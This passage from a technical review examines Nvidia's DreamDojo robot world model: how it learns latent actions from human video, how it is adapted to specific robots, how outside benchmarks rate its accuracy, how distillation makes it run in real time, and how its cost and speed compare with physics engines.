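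Gao and colleagues substituted latent actions for the commands, using the continuous form that Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had developed in *AdaWorld*. They decided against software that estimates hand poses from video because it leaves out arm movements and walking, and it works poorly when something blocks the view.

A latent action comes from a pair of networks that train together:

1. The encoder receives two successive video frames and compresses them into 32 numbers.
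2. The decoder receives the earlier frame and the 32 numbers, and tries to rebuild the later frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt frame comes closer to the real one.

At the resolution used here, 320 by 240 pixels, a colour frame contains 230,400 values, so the 32 numbers can't encode the whole later frame. They only need to encode what changed, because the decoder already has the earlier frame, with the table, the bag and the colour of the fruit. In first-person video of someone at work, the largest change is usually the movement of the hands.

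With f₁ and f₂ for the two frames and â for the latent action, training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[log p(f₂ | â, f₁)] − β · D_KL( q(â | f₁, f₂) ‖ p(â) )

The part before the minus sign is high when the decoder rebuilds the later frame well. The part after it is a penalty on the information in the latent action. For each of the 32 numbers, the encoder q outputs a bell curve of likely values instead of one fixed value. D_KL measures how far these curves depart from a standard bell curve, p(â), that is the same for every pair of frames. If they match it exactly, the latent action carries no information about the frames and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as the latent action becomes more precise.

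β sets the price. In *AdaWorld*, the standard price of 1 left the latent actions unable to express many kinds of movement, while removing the charge risked letting the background back in. DreamDojo sets β to one-millionth, so most of the compression probably comes from the limit of 32 numbers.

*AdaWorld* also provides good evidence that such numbers describe actions. Gao, Zhou and colleagues extracted the latent actions from one video and applied them to a different scene to see whether the same action would occur there. In human evaluations, this method scored 70.5% on scenes with a robot arm and 61.5% on everyday videos, while the best of three alternatives scored 3.5% and 21.5%. In DreamDojo, frame pairs with similar latent actions show people and robots making the same movement in very different surroundings.

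Once trained, the encoder can label any video with latent actions. Gao and colleagues used it to assign one to every pair of successive frames in their human recordings. They then trained Cosmos-Predict2.5 to take a starting frame and a series of latent actions, which stood in for commands, and generate the frames that followed. The network learned to follow a control signal, though not yet one that a robot issues.

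The decoder serves only to train the encoder. Like a simulator, it predicts a frame from an earlier frame and an action, but it makes a rough prediction in a single pass, and in *AdaWorld* the picture deteriorated after several rounds.

### What else gets into the 32 numbers

The encoder keeps whatever information best helps rebuild the later frame, and that information may not describe an action. When someone wearing a camera turns to look at the bag, the whole image shifts. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that latent actions may record camera motion or changes in appearance instead of what the hands did.

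DreamDojo's encoder has this problem. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave it the same frame twice. Nothing had changed, so the latent action should have been close to zero. On their measure, the typical response was 0.527, compared with 0.043 for a version they retrained. Shifting the image slightly, as a small camera movement would, also produced a strong response. Latent actions tended to be more similar for two moments from the same recording that showed different actions than for two moments from different recordings that showed the same action.

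Outcomes can also leak into the latent action, which may be worse. Lv, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* that the same arm movement can have different results depending on the contact. Suppose a hand closes on an orange and the orange squirts out. The encoder sees the frame with the escaped orange, so it can store the escape in the latent action. The video generator then receives the outcome it is supposed to predict, so training does less to teach it when an orange will slip. A robot's command doesn't include the outcome. Post-training can make up for this, but only from the robot recordings, which are far fewer than the human videos.

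Both teams propose fixes. Lv and colleagues use 32 numbers for the robot's own motion, which they train against drawings of its skeleton, and another 32 for everything else. They set the second 32 to zero when the model runs on real commands. Wei and colleagues retrain the encoder so that errors on the hands and the handled objects count more than errors in the background. They also train it to give similar latent actions to movements with the same verb, such as "pour", and latent actions close to zero when the two frames are identical. One hour of video brought about 80% of the improvement in following commands that they got from 1,000 hours, so the camera problem looks fixable with fairly little video. The leaking of outcomes may be harder to fix, because putting extra weight on the handled objects still encourages the encoder to record what happened to them.

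### The 44,711 hours

DreamDojo's human video comes from three collections. Nearly all of it is crowdsourced video from homes, factories, shops, schools and offices, with a text description of each task. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, a public collection made at Apple with Vision Pro headsets, which track every joint of the wearer's fingers. The collection covers 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. Gao and colleagues recorded the third, 55 hours of video, at a table in their own lab, with people wearing motion-capture gloves.

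| Collection | Hours | Share of hours | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-HV (crowdsourced) | 43,827 | 98.0% | 77% |
| EgoDex | 829 | 1.9% | 15% |
| In-lab | 55 | 0.1% | 8% |

Gao and colleagues sampled the collections at a 10:2:1 ratio, and the last column follows from this ratio. An hour of lab video therefore appeared in training about 80 times as often as an hour of crowdsourced video.

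Filming people avoids wear on robots, but objects still have to be reset between recordings. Someone who packs a bag has to unpack it before packing it again. Hoque and colleagues reduced this work by choosing many tasks that undo each other, such as plugging in and unplugging a charger, so that the end of one recording sets up the next.

Gao and colleagues say that their collection has 2,000 times as many scenes as the most diverse public robot datasets. This matches the roughly 1.1 million scenes in their comparison table divided by the 564 in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. But the table lists as many scenes as recordings, so it seems to count every recording as a new scene. Their text gives "more than 9,869 unique scenes", which would make the factor about 17. GPT, OpenAI's language model, estimated the number of skills, 6,015, from the text descriptions. That is 69 times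 the highest figure for any robot dataset in the table, although Gao and colleagues put the factor at 96. Even by the lower figures, this video is far more varied than any of those robot datasets.

DreamDojo's human video also adds to the video used to train Cosmos-Predict2.5. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, Nvidia filtered 35 million hours of footage down to about 200 million clips. Each lasts at least five seconds, so they total at least 278,000 hours, or six times as much as DreamDojo's human video. They include driving, nature scenes and physical events such as glass shattering and balls colliding. Nvidia removed cartoons and video games because their physics is unrealistic.

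DreamDojo's pretraining on 44,711 hours of video had "zero robot-in-the-loop", as The Decoder puts it, but earlier stages of training did use robot data. The clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5 include recordings from several robot datasets, and the latent action encoder was trained on human video and Nvidia's own recordings of the G1, the GR-1 and other robots.

Gao and colleagues pretrained two versions of DreamDojo, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, each for 140,000 steps on 256 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Each step used 1,024 clips, for a total of 143 million clips per version. Both versions share a separate latent action model with 700 million parameters.

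### Fitting the model to one robot

After pretraining, DreamDojo responds to latent actions, but a real robot's commands are lists of joint positions whose length depends on the robot. Gao and colleagues therefore replace the first layer of the small action network with an untrained one that fits the robot's commands. They then train all the weights on recordings that contain both the robot's video and its commands, by default for another 50,000 steps on 128 H100s. The new layer learns to turn joint commands into a signal that the rest of the network can use, so DreamDojo no longer needs latent actions.

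Changing every weight to fit the robot recordings may make the network lose some of what it learned from thousands of homes and shops, because the recordings may come from a few tables in one lab. Gao and colleagues found that the model still handled unfamiliar objects afterwards, but say they have not studied in depth how to preserve its earlier knowledge.

The DreamDojo paper describes the robot data as "small-scale". Two outside projects show how much data adapting the model can take. Wei and colleagues adapted their version of DreamDojo with about 300 hours of recordings from AgiBot, a two-armed robot. At Fan's estimate of three hours per robot per day, a single robot would need 100 days to record that much. *DreamDojo 2B G1 + SONIC (Continued Post-training)* used only 258 recordings of a Unitree G1, and the model adapted within about 1,000 steps, but it started from weights that Nvidia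 had already post-trained for the G1. Adding tasks for a familiar robot seems to take much less data than introducing a new one.

The type of recording matters too. DreamDojo is weak at unusual movements such as slapping and fast waving, and Gao and colleagues suggest widening the range of actions by adding recordings of policies controlling robots. Those recordings would include many failures, such as dropped oranges, which are rare in recordings of expert teleoperators.

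### What the real world still has to supply

For each new scene, DreamDojo needs only a starting image, such as a photograph of the packing table. This saves the most work in scenes like the kitchen drawer with forty tangled objects.

But a photograph doesn't show whether a milk carton is full, or what is at the bottom of the drawer. Someone who builds the scene in a physics engine has to choose a mass for the carton, and can look up or measure the right one. DreamDojo has no input for mass, so the simulated carton will move like a typical carton from the training videos, however full the real one is.

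An engineer can also set or randomize friction in a physics engine, but DreamDojo doesn't store friction as a number that anyone can change. Appearance is easier to vary, and Gao and colleagues used an image editor to change the backgrounds of the starting images for some tests. Editing an image can make a table look slippery, but whether the simulated block slides further depends on what the network learned about shiny tables.

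Much of the work in using a physics engine goes into building each new scene, while a new robot usually comes with a file from its manufacturer. DreamDojo needs only one photograph for a new scene, but a new robot requires a set of recordings from the real machine. DreamDojo is therefore much better suited to a warehouse with one model of arm and thousands of products than to a company that is still designing its robot. That company could use an engine to simulate a hand from its drawings, but would have to build the hand and record it before using DreamDojo.

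## How accurate are DreamDojo's predictions?

Gao and colleagues tested DreamDojo against recordings of a real GR-1 humanoid. They gave the model the first frame of a recording and the commands the robot had carried out. DreamDojo then generated 49 frames, about five seconds of video, and they compared these with the recorded frames.

### Six test sets

For three of the test sets, one for each collection of human video, the team found objects like those in the videos and had the robot handle them in the same way. The robot recordings used for post-training don't contain these situations, so a good score suggests that the model learned something from the human videos.

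The fourth set, Counterfactual Eval, covers actions that robot datasets leave out, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing it. It comes closest to testing Fan's basic claim, because a model that ignored its commands would probably show the robot picking up the toy.

The last two sets have 25 clips each and show scenes from the EgoDex and crowdsourced test sets with edited backgrounds. No real recording matches the edited scenes, so the team relied on human judges.

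### What the image scores measure

For the other four sets, Gao and colleagues used three standard scores. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the generated pixels and the real ones, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). PSNR expresses the same error in decibels (dB), and higher is better. At 21 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 9% of the full range. Each extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error.

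SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small patches of the two images, and gives 1 for a perfect match. LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so a lower score means a closer match.

A video can score well on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS and still get a contact wrong. Suppose the real gripper misses an orange, but the generated one picks it up. An orange 40 pixels wide covers about 1,260 of the frame's 307,200 pixels. The generated frame is wrong both where the orange should be and where it appears instead, and these two patches make up 0.8% of the picture. If their pixels are off by 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1 and the rest are perfect, the PSNR is about 29 dB. A video that showed the miss correctly but made every pixel too bright by 0.1 would have a PSNR of only 20 dB. SSIM and LPIPS penalize brightness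 errors less, but they also average over the whole frame, where the table and the wall take up far more space than the orange.

### How much the human video helped

Gao and colleagues first tested whether latent actions are a good substitute for real ones. Without pretraining on human video, the model scored 20.58 dB on the In-lab set. Pretraining on the lab's human video without action labels raised the score to 20.80 dB, and using latent actions raised it to 20.91 dB. Hand movements captured with special gloves gave 20.96 dB, so latent actions provided nearly nine-tenths of the gloves' improvement over no pretraining. On the EgoDex set, video without action labels didn't help, while latent actions added 0.39 dB.

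This is good evidence for latent actions as a method, but the gains are small. The 0.34 dB on the In-lab set amounts to about 7% less squared error. The finished models, which trained for longer and on all the human video, did somewhat better:

| Model, after post-training on the GR-1 | In-lab PSNR | In-lab SSIM | In-lab LPIPS | Counterfactual PSNR | Counterfactual SSIM | Counterfactual LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
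| Cosmos-Predict2.5, no added human video | 20.58 | 0.774 | 0.222 | 20.47 | 0.802 | 0.190 |
| DreamDojo-2B | 21.11 | 0.774 | 0.222 | 20.91 | 0.787 | 0.192 |
| DreamDojo-14B | 21.41 | 0.788 | 0.208 | 21.09 | 0.793 | 0.185 |

DreamDojo-2B had better PSNR than Cosmos on all four sets, but not better SSIM or LPIPS on any of them. The 14B model had the best LPIPS on all four sets, but its SSIM on the counterfactual set was lower than Cosmos's.

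The amount of video also mattered less than one might expect. In shorter training runs, the 55 hours of lab video alone raised the score on the In-lab set by 0.34 dB. Adding EgoDex and the crowdsourced collection, roughly 800 times as much video, raised it by only another 0.10 dB. Even on the test set that mirrors the crowdsourced video, the lab video accounted for 0.35 dB of the 0.45 dB total gain. These runs drew equally on each collection, so they may understate the value of the largest one.

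Changing how commands enter the network helped more. On the counterfactual set, a model without the added human video scored 19.45 dB with the original design and 20.98 dB with relative actions, chunked commands and the temporal loss. SSIM and LPIPS also improved. Chunking accounted for 1.30 dB of the gain. The finished DreamDojo-2B scored slightly lower, at 20.91 dB. These last two scores come from separate experiments, perhaps with different amounts of post-training, but they suggest that a difference of a tenth of a decibel means very little.

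### What the volunteers preferred

The human comparison is more informative than the image scores, which barely reflect contact. Twelve volunteers compared pairs of generated videos for 50 samples with edited backgrounds, with the real recording shown for reference. To judge physics, Gao and colleagues asked them to check whether objects persisted, kept their shape and moved only when something touched them. To judge how well the videos followed the robot's actions, the volunteers looked mainly at its pose and could declare a tie.

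| Comparison | Preferred for physics | Preferred for following actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B over Cosmos | 62.5% | 63.45% |
| DreamDojo-14B over Cosmos | 73.5% | 72.55% |
| DreamDojo-14B over DreamDojo-2B | 72.5% | 65.53% |

These clear preferences suggest that the human video is more useful than the PSNR figures indicate. Some of the 14B model's lead must come from its size, because it beat the 2B model, which was trained on the same human video, almost as often as it beat Cosmos on physics.

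However, the 73.5% preference rate shows only that DreamDojo-14B improved on a baseline, not how often its videos were physically correct. If an orange passes through the side of the bag in both videos, the volunteers still have to choose one.

Gao and colleagues say the model simulates slapping, fast waving and subtle failures poorly. Its errors on subtle failures make policies look more successful than they are. They also list the single camera view as a limitation. It can't show, for example, whether the fingers are touching an orange hidden behind the gripper.

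### Plausible contact and correct contact

Other teams have since counted DreamDojo's errors directly. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a rival model and compare it with four others, including DreamDojo. They took recordings of AgiBot robots and altered the arm's path so that the gripper would end up somewhere else. Each model predicted the result in 160 such cases, and three annotators looked for visible faults. These could be object faults, such as a second orange appearing from nowhere, or interaction faults, such as an orange rising with the gripper after the fingers have missed it.

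| Model | PSNR on the original commands | Object faults on altered commands | Interaction faults on altered commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.17 | 49.4% | 48.1% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.72 | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| DreamDojo | 19.27 | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.91 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue, before training against faults | 22.66 | 31.9% | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue, final version | 23.06 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

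PSNR is a poor guide to how accurately a model predicts interactions. Genie Envisioner scored 1.45 dB higher than DreamDojo but had more than three times as many interaction faults. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), also by the makers of a rival model, reports a similar result. DreamDojo-14B's PSNR differed by 1.3 dB between two comparisons, but an AI judge's rating of its interactions stayed at about 3.4 out of 5.

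DreamDojo did worst of the six at moving the gripper along the commanded path. It scored 0.64 on the altered commands, compared with 0.88 for the final DreamTrue (higher is better). *PrimeSim* (2026) warns that image scores don't measure this kind of control, which it also tests with commands that differ from the recorded ones.

Nobody ran DreamTrue's altered commands on a real robot, so the annotators could only count things that looked impossible. A generated video of an orange sitting firmly in the gripper passes, even if a real orange would have slipped out.

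*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with what really happened. The team includes DreamDojo's first author and some of the people who developed GE-Sim 2.0, which came first overall on both robots, so the test was not independent. Its design is still the most useful available. Robots picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and opened drawers in recordings of about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked the generated frame from the end of each attempt against statements about the real outcome, such as "The banana is on the table."

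Duan and colleagues trained DreamDojo-2B further for each robot they tested it on. Over the first 30 seconds, it scored 53 out of 100 for correct outcomes on AgiBot's G2 robot and 59 on another robot, YAM. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73 on G2 and 68 on YAM. All the models they tested became less accurate overall in longer runs. DreamDojo's 53 is less impressive than it seems, because some of the statements used for scoring can concern fruit that the robot never touched, and a model gets credit for leaving that fruit where it was.

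DreamDojo showed a visible interaction fault in about one in six cases, but got nearly half of the checked outcomes wrong. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and clip lengths differed. Still, wrong outcomes would be more common than visible faults if many of DreamDojo's predictions showed events that could have happened but didn't.

### How the predictions go wrong

Generated scenes tend to stay stable until the robot touches something. In *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests another video simulator, objects were typically stable before contact but sometimes disintegrated or turned into unrecognisable shapes afterwards. An early version of the model in *PAVXploreRL* (2026) made objects disappear when the gripper passed in front of them.

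DreamDojo also has trouble keeping objects and backgrounds consistent. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test from Peking University, had annotators check whether objects kept their shape, size and material and whether the background stayed stable. Across 30 GR-1 recordings, DreamDojo-2B passed 24% of these checks and DreamDojo-14B passed 42%. Happy Horse, a commercial video generator that takes written instructions instead of motor commands, passed 93%, so DreamDojo's low scores can't be explained by a standard too strict for any video model.

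The models can also get the effect of contact wrong. Every model in *WorldOracle* reproduced the movement of the arm or hand better than that of the object. On the G2, Cosmos 3, a newer Nvidia model, scored 89 for the arm's position and 45 for the object's. In one clip, the generated arm roughly followed the real one but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed. The models probably predict the arm better because the commands largely determine where it goes, but not what happens when it touches something.

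DreamDojo sometimes gets the robot's own motion wrong. When Wei and colleagues replaced the commands with zeros, the robot in DreamDojo's video kept moving. When they supplied the commands from a different video, the robot did not reproduce that video's motion. *PAVXploreRL* shows DreamDojo's gripper moving late, or not at all, in long runs. These examples don't show how often such errors occur. But if the simulated gripper at the packing table closes late and leaves an orange behind, an engineer may blame the policy for the simulator's error.

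Falling and sliding objects also move implausibly. Yang and colleagues tracked them and checked, for example, whether they accelerated steadily and bounced lower each time. The 2B model adapted to the GR-1 scored 25.5 out of 100, the best result among 12 model configurations. *WorldPhy* (2026) examined similarly fine details across 13 world models and found none consistently plausible.

Soft objects and precise contact are hard for video models as well as for physics engines. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) found both problems, along with difficulty on long tasks, when it had robots carry out the behaviour in the models' videos. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that most standard tests concentrate on moving rigid objects, and that few check whether a model can flag its own unreliable predictions. Without such a signal, an engineer has no easy way to know whether to trust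 a predicted video of an orange landing in the bag.

### Failures that turn into successes

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the generated video showed a failure when the robot's commands should fail. They took successful commands and altered them in six ways, which included halving the strength of the hand's commands, opening the hand while it carried the object, tilting the wrist, and making the arm reach 30% too far.

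Adapting DreamDojo to the GR-1 made it much better at predicting completed tasks. With good commands, the adapted 2B and 14B models both showed the robot completing 92% of the tasks. With spoiled commands, which should lead to failures such as a dropped object, the 2B model showed the failure in only 23% of cases and the 14B model in 13%. In the rest, the predicted video showed the robot succeeding anyway. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of successes.

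The exact percentages are uncertain because the team assumed that every spoiled command would fail and didn't check on a real robot, where a weak grip might sometimes hold. AI judges also did the scoring, though they agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. Even so, the result fits Gao and colleagues' acknowledgment that DreamDojo is weak with subtle failures.

### Whether larger models help

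Larger versions of DreamDojo generate better-looking video. The volunteers preferred the 14B model adapted to the GR-1, which also scored 53 for object consistency in *MiraBench*, compared with 43 for the 2B model.

There is no sign that a larger model predicts failures better. After adaptation to the GR-1, the 2B model correctly predicted 23% of failures and the 14B model 13%. Those percentages fit a test with 39 cases, which would mean nine correct failures against five, too few to conclude that the larger model is worse. Yang and colleagues highlight a bigger drop, from 48.7% to 12.8%, between the two models before adaptation. Those versions completed only 14% and 18% of tasks when given good commands, so the 2B model may have shown failures simply because it rarely showed success.

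Comparisons between different models don't show a clear benefit from size either. In *WorldOracle*'s tests on the G2 robot, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 scored 53 for correct outcomes over the first 30 seconds, the same as DreamDojo-2B. IRASim, with 0.7 billion parameters, scored 56, and the winner, GE-Sim 2.0, has 2 billion. These models also differ in design and training data, so size could still help if everything else were equal.

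Changing the training has had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues corrected the latent actions, which reduced errors in following robot commands by 35% for the 2B model and 30% for the 14B. Li and colleagues kept DreamTrue the same size and trained it further on altered commands, rewarding videos in which a second AI model found no faults. Interaction faults fell from 48% to 6%. But they acknowledge that the second model, which is also given only the video, may reward a prediction that looks right but is physically wrong.

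## Does DreamDojo save time, and what does it cost to run?

The original DreamDojo runs slower than real time. On a single H100, the 2B model generates 2.72 frames per second, so a minute of robot video at ten frames per second (600 frames) takes 3 minutes and 41 seconds to generate. In that time, a real arm at the packing table could make the one-minute attempt and someone could put the fruit back.

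### Why the original model is slow

DreamDojo spends most of its computation removing noise. It runs its main network 35 times to produce 12 frames, so 1.2 seconds of motion takes 4.4 seconds to compute. Lam reports in *Distilling Cosmos Transfer 1 Models* that another Nvidia video model took 36 steps and ran the network twice at each one, for a total of 72 runs. The second run was for classifier-free guidance, which compares the output with and without the instructions and exaggerates the difference. Gao and colleagues turned this off in DreamDojo because it brought little benefit.

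The network's attention layers, which pass information between latent frames, cause a further delay. In the original model these layers are bidirectional, so each latent frame also uses information from later ones, and the model has to finish the whole clip before any of it is usable. An operator controlling the simulated arm would wait more than four seconds to see the effect of a hand movement, then get twelve frames at once.

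### Training a faster copy

Distillation deals with both problems by training a faster copy, called the student, from the original model, called the teacher. The student starts with the teacher's weights and nearly the same design, but it removes the noise in 4 steps, and its attention is causal, so each latent frame draws only on earlier ones, within a window of 12 video frames. It can output each group of four video frames as soon as the group is ready, about every 0.37 seconds. Gao and colleagues used the student to control a simulated G1 live with a virtual-reality controller, on a desktop computer with an RTX 5090.

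Running the teacher with 4 steps instead of 35 would probably give poor video, because each step would have to remove much more noise. The student learns in two stages to take these larger steps.

The first is a warm-up. Gao and colleagues saved 10,000 of the teacher's denoising runs, each of which leads from a particular grid of noise to a particular finished video. The student G receives a noisy version x_σ from one of these runs and tries to output the finished video x₀ directly:

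L_warmup = E‖G(x_σ, σ) − x₀‖²

Jumping from pure noise to a video in one step would normally produce a blurred mix of possible outcomes. But a saved teacher run already shows which video the noise leads to, so the student has one definite target. Lam also found that a strong warm-up was critical when distilling the other Nvidia model from 72 network runs to one.

During the warm-up, the student builds on earlier frames from the teacher, but in use it has only its own. If it slightly blurs the edge of an orange, that blur becomes part of the input for the next frames, which may come out blurrier still. This buildup of errors is called drift. The second stage uses a method called Self Forcing, in which the student also builds on its own frames during training, so it learns to continue from imperfect ones.

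Once the student's video diverges from the teacher's, no saved teacher video continues from the same frames, so the student has nothing to copy. Gao and colleagues instead use distribution matching, which tests whether the student's videos look like the kind the teacher produces.

To find out, they add noise to a student video and pass it to two other networks. One is based on the teacher and estimates how the noisy video should change to become more like the teacher's videos. The other trains continually on the student's output and estimates how it should change to become more like the student's. With s_real and s_fake for the two estimates and θ for the student's weights, the gradient is

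∇L_distill = −E[(s_real(x_σ, σ) − s_fake(x_σ, σ)) · dG/dθ]

Training changes the weights so that the student's output moves in the direction s_real − s_fake. Suppose the student often draws oranges with a double outline. The network trained on the student's output (s_fake) treats the double outline as normal, while the teacher's network (s_real) favors a single one, so the difference points away from the double outline. Where the two networks agree, the student gets no correction.

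For the last change, Gao and colleagues had the student generate 13 to 49 frames. The teacher can only evaluate 13-frame clips, so they applied the loss to the last 13 frames. This trains the student to correct errors that build up over almost five seconds.

This should work well against faults that are visible within a second or so, such as blur, but less well against slow changes. If an orange turns into a lemon over 40 frames, any 13 of them may look normal. Both stages also compare the student with the teacher instead of with real recordings, so distillation can't correct the teacher's own mistakes, such as showing a successful grasp when the commands should fail.

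### One minute of video

Gao and colleagues tested both versions on recordings of the GR-1 doing tasks with several stages. Each model generated 600 frames, or one minute of video, on one H100.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 2.72 | 10.81 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 14.09 | 13.15 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.442 | 0.379 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.412 | 0.485 |
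| Frames generated at a time | 12 | 4 |
| Earlier frames it can use | 1 | 12 |

The student is four times as fast as the teacher, although it uses almost nine times fewer steps. Part of its running time probably goes to work that distillation doesn't shorten, such as turning latent frames back into video.

The student model's squared error is about 24% higher than its teacher's. Gao and colleagues advertise "stable real-time interactions at 10 FPS for over 1 minute", and their paper's introduction claims no degradation, though its results mention "minor degradation". "Stable" is reasonable if it means that the picture stays coherent, but the video doesn't stay close to what the real robot did. At the student's 13.15 dB, a typical pixel is off by 22% of the full range from black to white, and even the teacher's pixels are off by 20%. Some of this error is harmless, such as an arm that arrives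 half a second late, but the score doesn't distinguish it from errors that matter, such as a missing orange.

The student's memory also covers only twelve frames, or 1.2 seconds, so if the gripper hides an orange for two seconds, none of those frames show the orange.

Distillation also seems to reduce DreamDojo's gains from human video. On the counterfactual set, the full 2B model scored 0.44 dB higher than Cosmos-Predict2.5, which was not trained on the human video. After distillation, the lead fell to 0.11 dB, and DreamDojo's SSIM and LPIPS scores were slightly worse than those of the distilled Cosmos model. The lead held up better on the In-lab set, where it was 0.43 dB after distillation. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefits of human video survive distillation, which is fair for unfamiliar objects but doubtful for unusual actions.

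### Twenty attempts at packing fruit

The distilled model generates 10.81 frames per second of video that plays at about ten, so one H100 simulates the robot at 1.08 times real time. Gao and colleagues' own test of fruit-packing policies, with twenty rollouts of about 80 seconds each, shows what this means in practice. The rollouts come to

20 × 80 × 10 = 16,000 frames

At 10.81 frames per second, the simulation takes about 25 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the original model. The real robot would spend 27 minutes moving, so simulating on a single GPU saves about two minutes.

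The larger saving comes from not having to reset the scene by hand. If it takes a minute to put the fruit back after each attempt, the real test lasts 47 minutes and needs a person there throughout, whereas the simulated arm starts again from the same photograph. One H100 can also run overnight, generating about 1,550 one-minute attempts in 24 hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 240 for a real arm in an eight-hour shift.

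H100s are expensive to buy, but a lab can rent one. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the twenty rollouts cost about $1.25 with the distilled model and $5 with the original. These figures leave out scoring and the time the policy needs to compute its commands. Gao and colleagues had people watch the generated videos and count the fruit in the bag, which takes another 27 minutes at normal speed unless the lab automates the counting.

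All these speeds are for the 2B model. The 14B model, whose videos the volunteers preferred, has seven times as many parameters and needs correspondingly more computing for each frame. Gao and colleagues used 64 H100s to distill a version they had already adapted to the GR-1. A lab with a different robot would have to adapt and distill the model again before its first rollout.

### How fast a physics engine is

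Physics engines simulate far more steps per second than DreamDojo. Isaac Lab's *Performance Benchmarks* gives Nvidia's own measurements on a single RTX 4090. In the simplest task, a cart balancing a pole, the engine completes a total of 1.1 million steps per second across 4,096 simultaneous copies. It reaches 200,000 for a robot hand turning a cube and 94,000 for a G1 walking on rough ground.

Adding a camera slows the cart-and-pole simulation a lot, to 50,000 steps per second with only 1,024 copies running. That is still about 4,600 times DreamDojo's frame rate, on a cheaper GPU. The copies take up 16.7 GB of the GPU's memory, whereas four times as many fit into 3.3 GB without cameras.

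Contact also slows an engine down. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested two scenes on an RTX 5070 with rendering turned off. In one, a robot arm moves to random positions. In the other, a stack of 27 small cubes falls to the ground. The table shows steps per second when each engine ran as many copies of the scene as it could. MuJoCo Warp and MJX are versions of MuJoCo for GPUs.

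| Engine | Robot arm | Falling cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 |

Genesis was six times as fast as Isaac Lab with the arm but about twenty times slower with the cubes. A table full of loose oranges has more in common with the cubes, so the speeds for a single arm reveal little about how fast such a scene would run. Each step covers a hundredth of a second, so Isaac Lab still simulated well over an hour of falling cubes every second, and MJX almost a minute. MuJoCo Playground, the slowest engine in the test, ran only about 30 steps per second with the cubes, which is slower than real time.

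These numbers are only roughly comparable with DreamDojo's 10.81, partly because the GPUs differ. A step in a physics engine may cover a hundredth of a second, while a DreamDojo frame covers a tenth. Most of the engine figures are for calculating positions and forces without drawing anything, while DreamDojo produces a 640 by 480 image of whatever was in the photograph. The camera test is a closer comparison, but a cart and a pole are far easier to draw than a kitchen. *Performance Benchmarking*, from the makers of the ManiSkill simulator, warns that the number of objects, their shapes and the drawing method can all change the ranking, and that its own comparison with Isaac Lab isn't like for like.

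These figures all leave out the time it takes to build the scene. If an engineer needs two days to model the packing table and its soft bag, DreamDojo can finish twenty rollouts long before the physics engine can start. DreamDojo loses this advantage when a policy needs millions of attempts. Isaac Lab's reported speed for the walking G1 is 82,000 steps per second, including training. If the policy issues 50 commands a second, 15 minutes at that speed gives it 17 days of walking practice. One H100 running DreamDojo would take almost 16 days to generate that much video and cost about $1,100 at the same assumed price.

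### Running many copies

Fan's answer to this is to use more GPUs. Twenty H100s could run the twenty packing rollouts in parallel and finish in 74 seconds instead of 25 minutes. The cost would still be about $1.25, because the total computing time is the same. This would be useful to a lab that tests a new version of its policy every hour, which would have to buy twenty arms to get the same speedup with real robots.

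Extra GPUs don't make a single rollout faster, though, because each frame depends on the one before it. An 80-second attempt still takes 74 seconds however many GPUs the lab rents. Extra GPUs also don't close the gap with physics engines, which speed up with more hardware too. In Isaac Lab's tests on L40s, a data-centre GPU, the simulation of the walking G1 went from 72,000 steps per second on one card to 1.2 million on sixteen.

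The main difference is how many copies of the simulation fit on each GPU. In a physics engine, one more robot adds a small table of positions and velocities, so thousands fit on one GPU. DreamDojo has to run a 2-billion-parameter network for every few frames of every copy. It can process several copies together, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared five possible actions at once, but it still has to do the calculations for each copy.

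Memory limits the choice of GPU too. NVIDIA asks users of *FlashDreams*, its 2026 software library for running video world models at interactive speeds, to have a GPU with at least 80 GB of memory, and warns that smaller ones may run out. The library supports DreamDojo's base model, Cosmos-Predict2.5. But Gao and colleagues' demonstration on the RTX 5090 shows that the 2B version of DreamDojo can run on a consumer card, at least for one robot at a time.

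One weakness of running parallel copies of a physics engine is that their results may differ. Zhang and colleagues simulated a steel ball rolling into a stack of cubes in 16 copies, with identical starting positions and no randomization. In Isaac Lab, the cubes' final positions differed by about 4 cm on average between copies. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a collision magnifies the difference. Genesis and MJX gave the same result in every copy.

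### Faster learned simulators

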